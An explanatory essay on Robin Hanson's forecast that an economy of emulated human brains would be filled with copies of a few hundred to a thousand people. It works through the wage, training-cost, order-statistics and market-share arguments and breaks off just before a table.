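# Would an economy of emulated workers be filled with copies of a few hundred people?

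## What is an economy of emulated workers?

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. No one has yet built one for a human or any other mammal. If the technology arrived and the computers to run it became cheap, an emulation could hold a job, and copying its file onto another machine would create a second worker with the same skills. In an economy of emulated workers, such copies do most of the work that people now do. The economist Robin Hanson described one in *The Age of Em* (2016), covering its wages, cities, law and family life. He forecast that most of its workers, which he called "ems", would be copies of the thousand humans best suited to the jobs.

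### Scanning a brain and running it

To make an emulation, engineers would need a scan of the brain, a mathematical model of each type of cell in it, and a computer able to simulate all the cells together. Present scanning methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in animals. Technicians preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every nerve cell, or neuron, from one section to the next, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, which is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many junctions, or synapses.

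The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the connectome gives the number of connections between two cells but not the strength or delay of each connection, nor the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers use equations to represent what is missing. In the simplest common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, incoming signals add up as a voltage that steadily leaks away, and the cell sends out a pulse whenever the voltage crosses a threshold. More elaborate models follow the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. Recordings from living brains help to set the numbers in these equations and to test whether the finished model behaves as the brain did. The computer then calculates, in steps of a fraction of a second, how each cell's pulses affect the others, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sights and sounds and carries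 out the resulting movements.

Emulating a brain does not require a theory of how it thinks. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) compares this to running a Nintendo 64 game on a laptop. The emulator reproduces the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware, and the game then runs as it always did. The emulator's programmer did not have to understand the game. Likewise, the builders of a brain emulation would have to know how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, but not how billions of neurons produce a lawyer's judgement. They would still have to know which biological details to include, and nobody does yet. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole circuits among the details that might be necessary.

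Hanson assumes that people who can run a brain without understanding it cannot usefully reorganise it beyond a limited set of tweaks. An employer who wanted a much better worker would therefore have to find a better brain to copy.

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces the right behaviour by reproducing the brain's internal causes. They call a model that only matches the behaviour a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but, if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. Employers would have reason to care about the difference, since most jobs involve situations that nobody recorded in advance.

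A dispute over a fruit fly in March 2026 concerned the same distinction. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Michael Andregg (2026) announced that Eon Systems, the start-up he heads, had uploaded a fly with "91% behavior accuracy". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), followed two days later and described a more limited result. The team had linked an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to an existing virtual body, and the two exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. Only a handful of neurons steered the body, through links that the team partly chose by hand, and pre-trained controllers moved the legs. Learning and hormonal changes were largely missing. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the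 same video. The video was therefore poor evidence that anyone had uploaded a fly.

Brain mapping has advanced faster than emulation itself. The largest complete map so far, by number of neurons, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that it contains 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and they describe modelling it as out of reach. In mice, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with some 120,000 neurons, and current projects aim at ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and proofreaders have finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Mapping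 is also expensive. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to image a whole mouse brain and a further $7–21 billion to proofread it, though better tracing software has since cut the proofreading cost steeply. Recording living brains is harder still. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time, even in a worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon do it in a mammal. They propose instead to learn from worms, fish and flies how to infer a cell's behaviour from its structure. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is a few decades away.

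### What changes when a worker is software

Most of Hanson's economics follows from the fact that an emulation is a program. Anyone with the file and a spare machine can start a second emulation with exactly the same memories, skills and habits as the first, so training has to happen only once. The two then drift apart as they have different experiences. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* gives the example of a company with a thousand openings for programmers. The company can find one very able and very hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times, instead of searching for a thousand good ones.

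A program can also be saved and started again. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to store an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own experience. An emulated surgeon would still need sleep, because the need is part of the brain. The *Book Review* describes a hospital that saves the surgeon after one good night's rest, runs a copy until it tires, deletes that copy, and starts a new one from the same saved state for the next operation. This works for any job in which the worker doesn't need to remember earlier shifts. Saving a worker just after a holiday would likewise provide a permanent supply of workers fresh from a holiday.

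Emulations can run at different speeds, because more hardware can run the same brain faster. Hanson expects cost to rise in proportion to speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. An hour of experienced work would then cost about the same at any speed in that range. At a thousand times human speed, which he takes to be typical, an emulation would experience a year in about nine hours.

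An emulation needs no food or medicine, but someone has to pay for its hardware, electricity and cooling for as long as it runs. Comfort costs little, since a virtual house can be as large as its designer likes. The *Book Review* uses the example of retirement to show how closely an emulation's life depends on running costs. Suppose a year at human speed costs $100 and an emulation has saved $10. Invested at 1 per cent, the savings yield 10 cents a year, enough to run the emulation at a thousandth of human speed. It could go on indefinitely, experiencing about one week every twenty years, unless a war or collapse in the faster world outside switched off the machine.

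The *original* is the biological human whose brain was scanned. In Hanson's scenario, the first originals are people at the peak of their careers, who do not survive the scan, while later ones are young people better able to learn. A *clan* is all the copies descended from one original, including copies of copies. A *spur* is a copy made for a short task and then ended, or retired to a much slower speed. Spurs would do most of the work, many of them on tasks that take about an hour of their own time. Using them would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they had learned would be lost.

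Many people would refuse to become a spur, the copy that ends. Hanson expects emulations to see a spur's end as experience they have chosen not to remember, rather than as a death. The *Book Review* observes that the forecast hardly depends on whether they would be right. People who see it that way will volunteer to be copied, and the others will have little part in the economy.

### Hanson's forecast and its assumptions

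In Hanson's economy, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. Each clan goes by a single name, such as "John". The big clans know one another very well and discriminate against rarer ones. Hanson compares the typical worker's ability with that of today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The *Book Review* mentions trillions of emulations. One trillion split among a thousand clans would give the average clan a billion members. Competition among so many willing copies would keep pay close to the cost of running them, however gifted they were. Output might double every few weeks, and biological humans would live comfortably on the margins of this economy, no longer needed for most jobs.

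Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap, then applies standard findings from economics, physics and other fields to one part of life after another. Where a detail is uncertain, he picks the likeliest value or the one that keeps the analysis simple. He assumes that engineers will learn to emulate brains, perhaps within a century, while the brain remains poorly understood. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and the forecast depends heavily on this assumption. He grants that governments could restrict copying if they acted together worldwide, but they would need strong surveillance to enforce the rule, which he thinks would be hard to manage.

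He assumes less about the legal position of emulations. His account would hold under many legal systems, so long as people usually create emulations to fill jobs that yield a few times the cost of the hardware. He argues that even slavery would change this economy less than one might expect, because an owner could take little from a worker whose wage barely covers running costs. This argument is about profit, and it does not settle how owners would treat the workers or who would hold power over them.

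The *Book Review* quotes Hanson as expecting his analysis to be useful in "at least 30% of future situations" if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall. If we treat these minimums as exact figures and assume the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, they imply a one in three chance that the assumptions hold (0.10 divided by 0.30). The implied chance is lower if the analysis has some use even when the assumptions fail.

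The reviewer admires the book but thinks it overstates the case for long-range forecasting. One of Hanson's examples of success is a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins made 28 predictions about the coming century, but the *Book Review* counts only eight as even somewhat correct. Watkins expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. The reviewer sees a similar risk in Hanson's habit of assuming that competition will push future people towards the best possible institutions. This objection applies most strongly to the fine detail, such as Hanson's two pages on how emulations might swear. The prediction that work will be concentrated in a few clans requires much weaker assumptions, namely that copying is cheap and that employers are free to hire whichever copies give the most work for the money.

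Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive while other kinds of artificial intelligence were less than halfway to human-level ability, leaving a substantial period of high demand for emulated labour. AI progress by late 2026 has made that order of arrival unlikely. His forecast is therefore best read as a claim about whose minds would fill the jobs if copied human minds ever did most of the work.

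## Why would wage competition favour copies of so few people?

The argument predates *The Age of Em* by more than twenty years. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined a contract lawyer who has become an "upload", his term then for an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with none of them.

Suppose she does not care whether the world contains more people like her. She would then agree to another copy if she expected it to find its life worth living, which depends largely on what it could earn. Her *reservation wage* is the lowest pay at which she would agree. It consists of the *subsistence wage*, which just covers hardware, energy and cooling, plus whatever else she insists on, such as time off. Her feelings about copies can also change her reservation wage. She will accept less if she would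 enjoy their company, and ask for more if she dislikes the extra competition for legal work.

The copy needs no savings, because a lender can pay for its computer and take repayments out of its wages. As long as contract lawyers earn more than the lowest wage she would accept, counting the repayments, she and the lender both have a reason to make another copy.

Each new copy of a contract lawyer adds to the supply and pushes pay down. Suppose that human contract lawyers earn $50 an hour and that running an emulated one costs $1.00 an hour, including loan repayments. Three equally good lawyers have been emulated. Cleo would agree to be copied if the copies earned at least $30 an hour, Ben if they earned $5 and Ada if they earned $1.20. All three multiply at first, but Cleo's copying stops when pay falls to $30 and Ben's when it falls to $5, while Ada's continues until pay reaches $1.20. Clients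 buy far more legal work at that price, so there are more contract lawyers than before. Nearly all of them are copies of Ada, and Ben, Cleo and the human lawyers have lost their work to her.

Hanson accepts that most people might refuse to be copied on such terms. Their refusal would not keep wages up, because Ada's copies could fill every vacancy they left. But his argument does require a few people like Ada, enough that they cannot conspire to keep their pay high. If she were the only one, her clan could limit its numbers and hold pay just under Ben's $5. Competition from a second such lawyer, willing to work for about $1.20, would prevent this.

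Hanson thought that few productive people today would work at subsistence level, so wages might level off well above it. But lenders would look for the exceptions, since a capable borrower with modest demands is the most likely to repay. In *The Age of Em*, he expects that scanning a thousand people and finding a thousand useful tweaks to their minds would be enough to bring almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

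### Trading ability against pay

Ada, Ben and Cleo were equally good at the job. When workers differ in ability, an employer compares what they charge for the same amount of work, and Hanson specifies that the wages in his argument are "per product produced, not per time spent". The rule is easy to put in symbols. Let *h* be the hourly cost of running an emulation, *m* the extra hourly income that a particular person insists on, and *q* the amount that person produces in an hour. A copy of that person then produces each unit of work at a cost of

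(h + m) / q.

Making more copies of someone is profitable as long as customers will pay more for a unit of work than that person's cost per unit, (h + m)/q. The additional copies lower the price until it equals the lowest cost per unit among all candidates. Candidates with a higher cost per unit then cannot cover their costs.

Ada drafts one contract an hour and needs $1.20 an hour, so her contracts cost $1.20 each. Dora drafts 1.03 an hour, so she can match Ada's price while earning 3 per cent more, or just under $1.24 an hour. Each spends $1 an hour on hardware, which leaves Ada with 20 cents and Dora with 23.6 cents, or 18 per cent more. If Dora holds out for $1.25 an hour, her contracts cost more than $1.21 each and Ada's clan gets all the work.

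An employer who looks only at cost per contract has no reason to care whether a low figure comes from a large *q* or a small *m*. The dispute over able and docile workers starts here. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" people.

The running cost also depends on what a worker will agree to. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson compares an emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen with a spur that works for eight hours and ends. The spur needs a third as much hardware per hour of work. If neither asked for extra income, the one that insisted on waking up the next day would have to be three times as productive to compete. The best candidates for a job probably rarely differ that much in skill.

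The formula is based on adding up workers' output. This works for contracts and spreadsheets but less well for surgery, because two surgeons who are each half as good cannot replace one good surgeon. In such work, a small *q* would disqualify a candidate at any wage, and ability would matter more than the formula implies.

### Why comparative advantage protects people less

Today, less able people find work even when someone else could do every part of it better. Economists explain this by comparative advantage. Suppose that in a ten-hour day Ada can draft ten contracts or clean ten offices, while Hugo can draft two contracts or clean eight offices. In the time it takes to clean one office, Ada could draft a whole contract, but Hugo could draft only a quarter of one. They get more done if Ada drafts and Hugo cleans, so Hugo has a job.

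Hugo has that job because Ada can work only ten hours a day. If Ada is an emulation, an employer can run another copy of her for $12 a day to clean offices while the first keeps drafting. The copy cleans ten offices at $1.20 each. An emulation of Hugo would clean eight, earning $9.60 at the same price, less than the $10 it costs to run. The computer's owner would do better to run a copy of Ada on it.

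Comparative advantage still applies to whatever remains scarce, which in this economy is hardware that can run one person as easily as another. The biological Hugo's brain, however, can run only Hugo, so he loses nothing by selling a day's cleaning for $9.60. He will still find work, but no economic law guarantees that it will pay for his food and rent. According to the io9 interview, wages near the emulations' subsistence level are far below what a human needs to survive.

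Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models the same change for a whole economy, in which jobs vary in how much advantage humans have over machines. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs that suit them best, and human wages rise because having one job done better makes the others more valuable. Later, machines become cheap enough to replace human workers on a large scale, and their numbers grow as fast as the demand for labour. Wages then fall along with the price of computers, which halves every two years in his numerical example. Being relatively good at a job therefore gives workers little protection once the supply of better workers is unlimited. The model treats all machine workers as alike, so it can't be used to predict which people employers would copy.

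Unlimited supply also changes which workers firms want. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes in his Econlib review, Hanson argues that the most skilled emulations can be "just as plentiful" as any others. The extra pay that clever or healthy people now receive would mostly disappear, although pay would still reflect the cost of training for a particular job. Because lawyers and janitors would cost roughly the same, firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today.

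Trades that reward different mixes of traits could still each be filled by copies of a different person. Gwern Branwen's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* (2017) shows that even when two traits are very closely related, with a correlation of 0.95, the highest scorer out of a million people on one trait will almost never be the highest on the other. The best contract lawyer in the world is therefore unlikely to be the best cleaner as well.

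### Training costs and superstars

A clan has to train only once for each job, so its size affects what it can charge. In the io9 interview, Hanson calculates the wage for a job as the sum of the hardware cost, the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra payment it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work.

Suppose learning contract law takes 20,000 hours of running time and costs $20,000, and a lawyer then works for another 20,000 hours. A lawyer with no copies has to recover $1.00 of training costs per working hour, on top of Ada's $1.20. If a thousand copies share the training cost, each has to recover only a tenth of a cent per hour. A large clan can therefore charge much less than a small one with the same ability and demands.

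The cost of training also protects whoever trained first. Suppose a newcomer would be 1 per cent more productive than Ada but has not yet studied law. Ada's training is already paid for, so her clan can keep charging $1.20 a contract. The newcomer's advantage is worth 1.2 cents an hour, so recovering the $20,000 cost of training would take about 1.7 million hours of work, or 83 full careers. Investors would fund the newcomer at once in a trade with millions of jobs, but would leave a speciality with only twenty jobs to Ada. The smallest trades might therefore go to people who are very good, though not the best, and already trained.

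Hanson compares copying workers to the software business, where the first copy of a program costs a lot and the rest cost almost nothing. Software companies recover their development costs by charging more than an extra copy costs to make, and he expects clans to do the same by controlling how many copies they make. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he describes contracts under which a clan pays for its members' training and marketing in return for a share of their wages. He argues that clans without such contracts would go bankrupt, but a commenter on the blog doubts that any contract could stop a copy facing deletion from undercutting the others.

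The economist Sherwin Rosen found a similar pattern among entertainers in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). As the Minneapolis Fed summarises it, Rosen wanted to explain why the top performers earn so much more than those just below them, when most of the audience can barely hear a difference. He gave two conditions. First, lesser talent must be a poor substitute for greater talent, so that several mediocre concerts do not make up for one superb one. Second, one performance must be able to serve many people at little extra cost, as a broadcast or a recording does. The best singer can then supply the whole market, and can far outsell rivals who are only slightly worse.

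Recordings let one singer serve a large market, but they can't do the same for someone who drafts contracts or cleans offices. Copying people would extend Rosen's second condition to nearly every job. A singer grows rich because nobody else may sell her recordings, while Ada's copies would compete with one another unless the clan restrained them. The typical copy of a superstar would therefore earn close to its running costs, and the money would go to whoever collects the clan's small margin. At Dora's extra 3.6 cents an hour per copy, a clan of a billion would take in $36 million an hour.

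Economists disagree about Rosen's premise that the stars are the most talented, and Adler (2005) notes in *Stardom and Talent* that they have not settled how talent and success are related in the arts. His theory, first published in 1985, is that people enjoy an artist more when they can talk about the artist with others who know the work. An early lead can then grow even when several artists are equally gifted. Employers might likewise prefer a clan they already know. Hanson thinks that a large family of standardised lawyers would have an advantage in building a reputation, and that the earliest uploads might keep an edge over later ones who are just as well qualified. If Adler's mechanism applies to hiring, a few clans would still get most of the work, but some of them would be in that position because they started early.

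### How far ahead is the best person in the world?

If the best worker were barely better than the next hundred, small differences in pay demands would decide who got each job. Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, which Hanson drafted for the paperback edition of his book, estimates how much better the best worker would be. It uses order statistics, the mathematics of how far apart the largest values in a sample tend to lie.

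Hanson assumes that ability at a job follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that each person's ability is an independent draw from it. Out of 10 billion draws, the highest lies on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. Branwen's calculation gives 6.45. The gap between the best and the second best averages 0.147 standard deviations, with 0.075 between the second and the third and 0.05 between the third and the fourth. (The post's opening remark that one person in ten billion lies at least six standard deviations above the mean is a slip, since the true figure is about one in a billion. The later calculation does not use it.)

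Hanson uses the distribution of present-day wages, which is roughly log-normal, to turn these distances into output. In a log-normal distribution, each additional standard deviation multiplies the wage by the same factor, which his results imply is about 1.25. The best person in the world at a task then produces four to five times as much as the median person, just over 3 per cent more than the second best and 5 per cent more than the third best.

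Hanson converts the 3 per cent margin into leisure. If emulations are most productive when they work ten hours a day, seven days a week, the best clan can work about 20 minutes less each day and still match the output of the second-best clan. This is in addition to the six minutes of breaks an hour that workers need to be most productive. The calculation assumes that clans do not coordinate on wages. The best clan could also use the margin for something else, and Hanson agrees in the comments that it is not obvious what clans would choose.

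Hanson gives four reasons for thinking that 20 minutes is too low. First, employers will want people of certain ages, so the pool is smaller than 10 billion, and the top values in a smaller sample lie further apart. Even cutting the pool to one billion, however, adds only about a minute. Second, most real traits have thicker tails than a normal distribution, which puts more distance between the people at the very top. Third, over the previous eleven years, each of the five richest people in the world was on average about 10 per cent richer than the next, and a gap of that size between workers' incomes would pay for an hour of leisure a day. This is weak evidence about productivity, because fortunes depend heavily on what people own. Fourth, the leading clans might cooperate. If the best two agreed on wages and competed only with the third, they could take 30 and 10 extra minutes a day instead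 of 20 and none. Hanson settles on an estimate of two to six extra minutes of leisure for each hour of work.

Using wages to estimate the spread of ability is the most doubtful step. Today's wages are for people in different occupations, and ability within one job could vary more or less than they suggest. If each standard deviation multiplied output by 1.5 instead of 1.25, the best worker would produce about 13 times as much as the median and 6 per cent more than the runner-up. A commenter on the post adds that the gap between the best and the median grows with the difficulty of the job, and becomes infinite for work that half the population cannot do. But the best worker's competitor for the job is the runner-up, and the lead over the runner-up changes much less than the lead over the median.

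No employer could detect a lead of 3 per cent in an ordinary job interview, so it would hardly matter there. An employer of emulations could detect it by running hundreds of copies of each candidate on the same tasks and comparing the averages. But the lead is so small that a candidate near the top who insisted on an extra half-hour off each day could lose the job to a slightly less able rival.

### Laws, cartels, local knowledge and variety

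Governments could forbid or limit copying, but Hanson doubts that they could enforce such a rule worldwide. He argues that a ban in only some countries would merely delay the transition. Delay would increase inequality, he says, because hardware would be cheaper by then, so the first uploads could run faster and build up a longer lead in experience. In the io9 interview, he similarly says that places with minimum wages would lose out to their competitors and that businesses would evade the minimums with hidden copies.

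These replies work well against a rule that one city adopts alone, but less well against an agreement among the major powers. Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few hot cities densely packed with computers, which would be hard to hide from inspectors.

The law's effect would depend on its form as well as its reach. Suppose a government enforced a minimum wage higher than any candidate's reservation wage. Every worker would cost the same per hour, so employers would choose whoever had the largest *q*. Being willing to work for less would no longer help anyone get hired, but the work would be as concentrated as before. A limit on the number of copies per person would instead spread the work among more people. If each original could have at most 10,000 copies, a workforce of a trillion would need at least 100 million originals. Ada's time would be scarce again, and Hugo would once more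 find work through comparative advantage.

Workers could also try to keep wages up by agreement. Hanson assumes that they will not, and his argument depends heavily on this. He states the assumption openly in the passage that Caplan quotes for Econlib, along with the assumption that enough emulations will be willing to copy themselves. According to the order statistics, if the three best clans in a trade joined forces, the best of them could raise its pay by about 6 per cent before the fourth-best clan undercut it. A much larger rise would require many more clans to join. The thousandth-best person out of 10 billion lies about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a pact among the top thousand could raise the best clan's pay by roughly a third. All thousand clans would have to keep to the pact, and so would each clan's own members.

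This calculation assumes that the next-best person has already been scanned and trained, and so can undercut the best at short notice. If scanning and training are expensive, a few established clans could keep their pay well above running costs, as long as it stayed too low for a lender to profit from funding a rival. The work would still go to a few clans, but their members would be better off than Hanson forecasts.

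Many jobs depend on knowledge that even an able newcomer lacks. Hanson acknowledges that every job is a little different and that people learn most of their work by watching colleagues. In the early days most of those colleagues would be humans working at human speed, so a fast emulation would gain little from its speed. Early emulations would also lack good bodies, which is why he expects janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers'. But he argues that the need for local knowledge would only delay emulations' entry into these jobs. If the wage in a trade exceeds an emulation's minimum, including the cost of learning the trade, lenders will finance copies to learn it.

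Workers must also learn how their particular firm works, and only copies in the same workplace can share the cost of that training. Suppose it takes 500 hours. For a copy with a career of 20,000 hours, this adds 2.5 per cent to costs, which nearly cancels the best clan's lead over the runner-up. A firm would therefore have little reason to replace a good worker who already knew the place with a marginally better one, but it would have good reason to replace a median worker with someone four times as productive. Once one copy had learned the firm's ways, the firm could also fill later openings by copying that worker.

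Customers and employers may want variety for its own sake. Hanson concedes that a large family of copies might think too much alike to do well in creative trades. He expects the copies themselves to reduce the problem, because a member of a family of a million would try hard to be different from the rest. He also expects products to vary less in an economy this competitive, as buyers give up some choice for lower prices. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he believes that between a few hundred and a thousand people would supply all the variation in values and productivity that the economy needs.

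That last figure is a judgement, but the wage argument does not depend on it. If customers like variety enough to pay 11 per cent more for a less familiar lawyer, a clan that is 10 per cent less productive than the leader can stay in business. A taste for variety therefore adds clans where customers will pay for it, but few in work such as bookkeeping, where they never notice who did the job.

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* allows that some customers may insist on a human worker, since being served by a real person might carry status. Biological humans would keep those jobs because no copy could compete for them. If people keep spending a fixed share of the economy's output on such services, human wages rise with total output even after machines have taken over the other jobs. In Hanson's example, the share is 5 per cent and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every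 18.

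## How many originals would there be?

Hanson has given at least three answers: a few dozen people, a few hundred, and a thousand. He reached them in different ways, and they are not all counts of the same thing.

The lowest number comes from Hanson's 1994 article. He considered a world in which creating an upload from a brain costs far more than copying an existing one, or in which computers are already cheap enough to run even the earliest uploads very fast. The first people uploaded might then have a strong advantage over equally qualified latecomers, and billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job.

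In an Overcoming Bias post on the future of inequality, Hanson expects most emulations to come from "a few hundred well-known clans". He argues that a few clans will dominate each occupation, as a few firms now dominate each product category. He adds that people may prefer to deal with types they have come to know over a lifetime, as foragers did, which would favour the few hundred types that nearly everyone knows. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he describes most emulations as copies of "the few hundred most productive humans".

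The *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* raises the number to a thousand. Hanson uses that figure both for the number of scanned humans by which competition has pushed wages close to running costs and for the number of clans that earn most of the wages. Engineers might have to scan far more than a thousand people to find the thousand whose copies form those clans. Any number of small clans could also share the rest of the work, so there could be tens of thousands of originals even if the forecast is right. The thousand may just be a round number, since Hanson often picks a simple value where he cannot estimate one.

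Familiarity does set some limit, because nobody can know a million types of person well. The *Introduction* puts forager bands at roughly 20 to 50 people and farming communities at 500 to 2,000, so a worker who knew a thousand clans would know about as many types of person as a farming community had members. But workers in different trades or cities could know different clans. If lawyers deal with one set of 300, builders with another, and other trades with their own, the economy can hold thousands of clans without anyone having to deal with unfamiliar ones.

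### How long would the first uploads keep their lead?

The estimate of a few dozen depends on early uploads staying ahead of better people scanned later. Hanson thinks the early uploads may have more experience and lower costs, and that employers will regard them as "a proven commodity".

Suppose engineers first scan 36 people and later another 964, who are no better or worse on average. The best of the thousand at a particular job has a 3.6 per cent chance of being one of the first 36. Under the assumptions Hanson used to estimate the best worker's lead, the best of a thousand produces about 28 per cent more than the best of 36. The early uploads would need an offsetting advantage of that size to keep the job.

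The true gap could be larger, because the first volunteers might not be chosen for skill. Hanson's 1994 article suggests that many could be cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) if permission to experiment on their brains were easier to get.

The early uploads' lead in experience, which looks like their strongest advantage, would have a limit if minds grow inflexible with age, as Hanson expects. On The Jim Rutt Show he says that an emulation has to retire after roughly a century of its own time because it can no longer compete with younger workers. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would live through that century in about five weeks, so a gifted newcomer could catch up quickly once someone had paid for the scan. An early clan could start again from saved copies of its younger members, but those copies would lack the later experience.

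Whether anyone would pay to scan and train a newcomer depends on how many emulated workers the trade employs. A newcomer who is 1 per cent more productive than Ada, the emulated contract lawyer, would need 83 careers to repay the $20,000 cost of training alone. If scanning costs a further $10 million, the figure rises to some 42,000 careers, or about 835 million hours of work. A few thousand emulated lawyers would take too long to do that much work for replacing Ada to be worthwhile, but a billion would do it in less than an hour. Expensive scanning therefore protects the first uploads while emulations are scarce, but protects them very little once there are billions of copies of each.

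A track record might protect them for longer, and there is some evidence for this from consumer markets. *Some Empirical Regularities in Market Shares* (Kohli and Sah, 2006) cites an earlier study of anti-ulcer drugs and packaged goods in which a brand's share fell with the square root of its order of entry, so the fourth brand to arrive would have half the share of the first. If a thousand clans followed the same rule, the first 36 would do about 17 per cent of the work. That is nearly five times what they would do if all clans had equal shares, but far from filling almost every kind of job. Even this may overstate the benefit of being early, since Kohli and Sah find similar patterns of inequality among brands without using order of entry.

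Early clans would also learn things that are of little use to anyone else. Gwern Branwen's speculative essay *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* describes families of biological clones that learn their own weaknesses over time and run schools with lessons designed for one kind of mind. A clan of emulations could similarly learn which training suits it and which colleagues it works well with, and could pass this on when a worker retired. A newcomer would have to start without this knowledge. Branwen doesn't estimate the benefit, but it would have to be large to make up for a 28 per cent difference in output.

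### What brand shares suggest about clans

Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias relies on the *tail power*, an exponent that describes how quickly items become rarer as their size increases. Doubling the size halves the number of items at least that large if the tail power is one, and cuts it to a quarter if the power is two. A lower power means more inequality, and below one, the few largest items hold most of the total. Hanson gives a power of two for the number of species in a genus, about 1.4 for individual wealth, and one for nations, cities and firms.

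Hanson argues that groups have become more unequal over history as their members' successes have become more closely linked. People who share a surname mostly succeed or fail on their own, but copies of one person would share a reputation, so an employer who liked one would be more willing to hire the others. He therefore expects the clans in an occupation to resemble the brands in a product category, where the tail power is often below one.

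His data come from Kohli and Sah, who studied 1,171 brands in 91 American product categories. The 506 food brands were on sale in one large south-western urban market between 1993 and 1995, and the 665 sporting-goods brands were on sale nationally in 1999. For each category, Kohli and Sah fitted the formula

share of the brand ranked *r* = *A* / (*a* + *r*)^*b*,

where *A*, *a* and *b* are constants. The tail power is one divided by *b*, so a *b* above one means a tail power below one.

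Hanson reports that 83 per cent of the categories with a statistically significant estimate had a tail power below one. The largest share of any brand was 75 per cent. Kohli and Sah's published estimates for the 48 food categories are consistent with this, with *b* above one in 44 of them. In 17 of those 44, they set *b* at a ceiling of 10 because higher values barely improved the fit. Most of those 17 categories have few brands, and an exponential curve fits them about as well as a power law. Without the 17, *b* is above one in 27 of 31 categories, or 87 per cent.

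Near the top of the ranking, *a* matters as much as *b*, so a high *b* does not by itself mean that one brand dominates. One food category has 21 brands, a *b* of 3.35 and an *a* of 16.92, and on the fitted curve its leader sells only about 20 per cent more than the runner-up. In another category, with five brands, a *b* of 0.75 and an *a* of −0.99, the leader sells more than twenty times as much as the runner-up. Yet the first category would count as more concentrated if judged by tail power alone. Hanson's 83 per cent is therefore weak evidence about how much work the largest clans would get. Kohli and Sah also left out brands with less than 1 per cent of the market, so we cannot tell from their data how many tiny competitors survive.

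Brands are also an imperfect model for kinds of worker. Shoppers choose partly by taste and habit, whereas an employer could measure even small differences in output. And a weaker clan cannot acquire the leader's brain the way a food maker can imitate a leading brand's recipe. Both differences suggest that work would be more concentrated than sales of food or sporting goods. But employers may need workers who know their firm, which would give local candidates an advantage that brands don't have.

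Concentration varies widely even among ordinary products. *Category–level drivers of the market share–rank power law relationship* covers 790 categories of packaged goods and finds that market shares are more equal where promotion is heavy or people buy in large volumes, and less equal where prices are high. These conditions have no clear equivalent in a market for emulated labour, so there is no obvious reason to expect the exponent from one set of groceries to apply there.

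Unequal market shares also don't prove that the leading brand is better. Kohli and Sah call their analysis descriptive, and one theory they discuss treats every possible division of purchases among the brands as equally likely. Under that theory, the largest of ten brands would average 29 per cent of sales and the smallest 1 per cent, even though only luck separates them. A few clans could come to dominate an occupation in the same way.

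### The effective number of originals

A simple count gives a clan with a billion members the same weight as a clan with ten. The *effective number of originals* accounts for the difference. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of the clans' shares of the work. Four clans with equal shares give an effective number of four, but if one does 97 per cent of the work and the other three do 1 per cent each, the effective number is about 1.06.

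The shares should be measured in running time, because a spur may last only an hour and emulations may differ in speed by a factor of a million or more. A commenter on Hanson's post argues that counting emulations makes no sense, since firms would start and stop them as freely as a program calls a function. Measuring running time largely avoids this problem, because we can add up the hours of computing that went to copies of Ada without deciding where one emulation ends and the next begins.

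Suppose there are 300 clans and that each clan's size is proportional to one divided by its rank, which corresponds to a tail power of one. The second clan is half as large as the first, the third is a third as large, and so on. The largest clan's share is

1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/300) = 1 / 6.28,

or about 16 per cent. The thirteen largest clans do half the work. The squared shares add up to 0.0416, so the effective number of originals is about 24.

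The table gives the effective number for each of Hanson's estimates at three levels of inequality, with "a few dozen" read as 36 and "a few hundred" as 300. Each clan's size is proportional to its rank raised to the power −1/2, −1 or −2.

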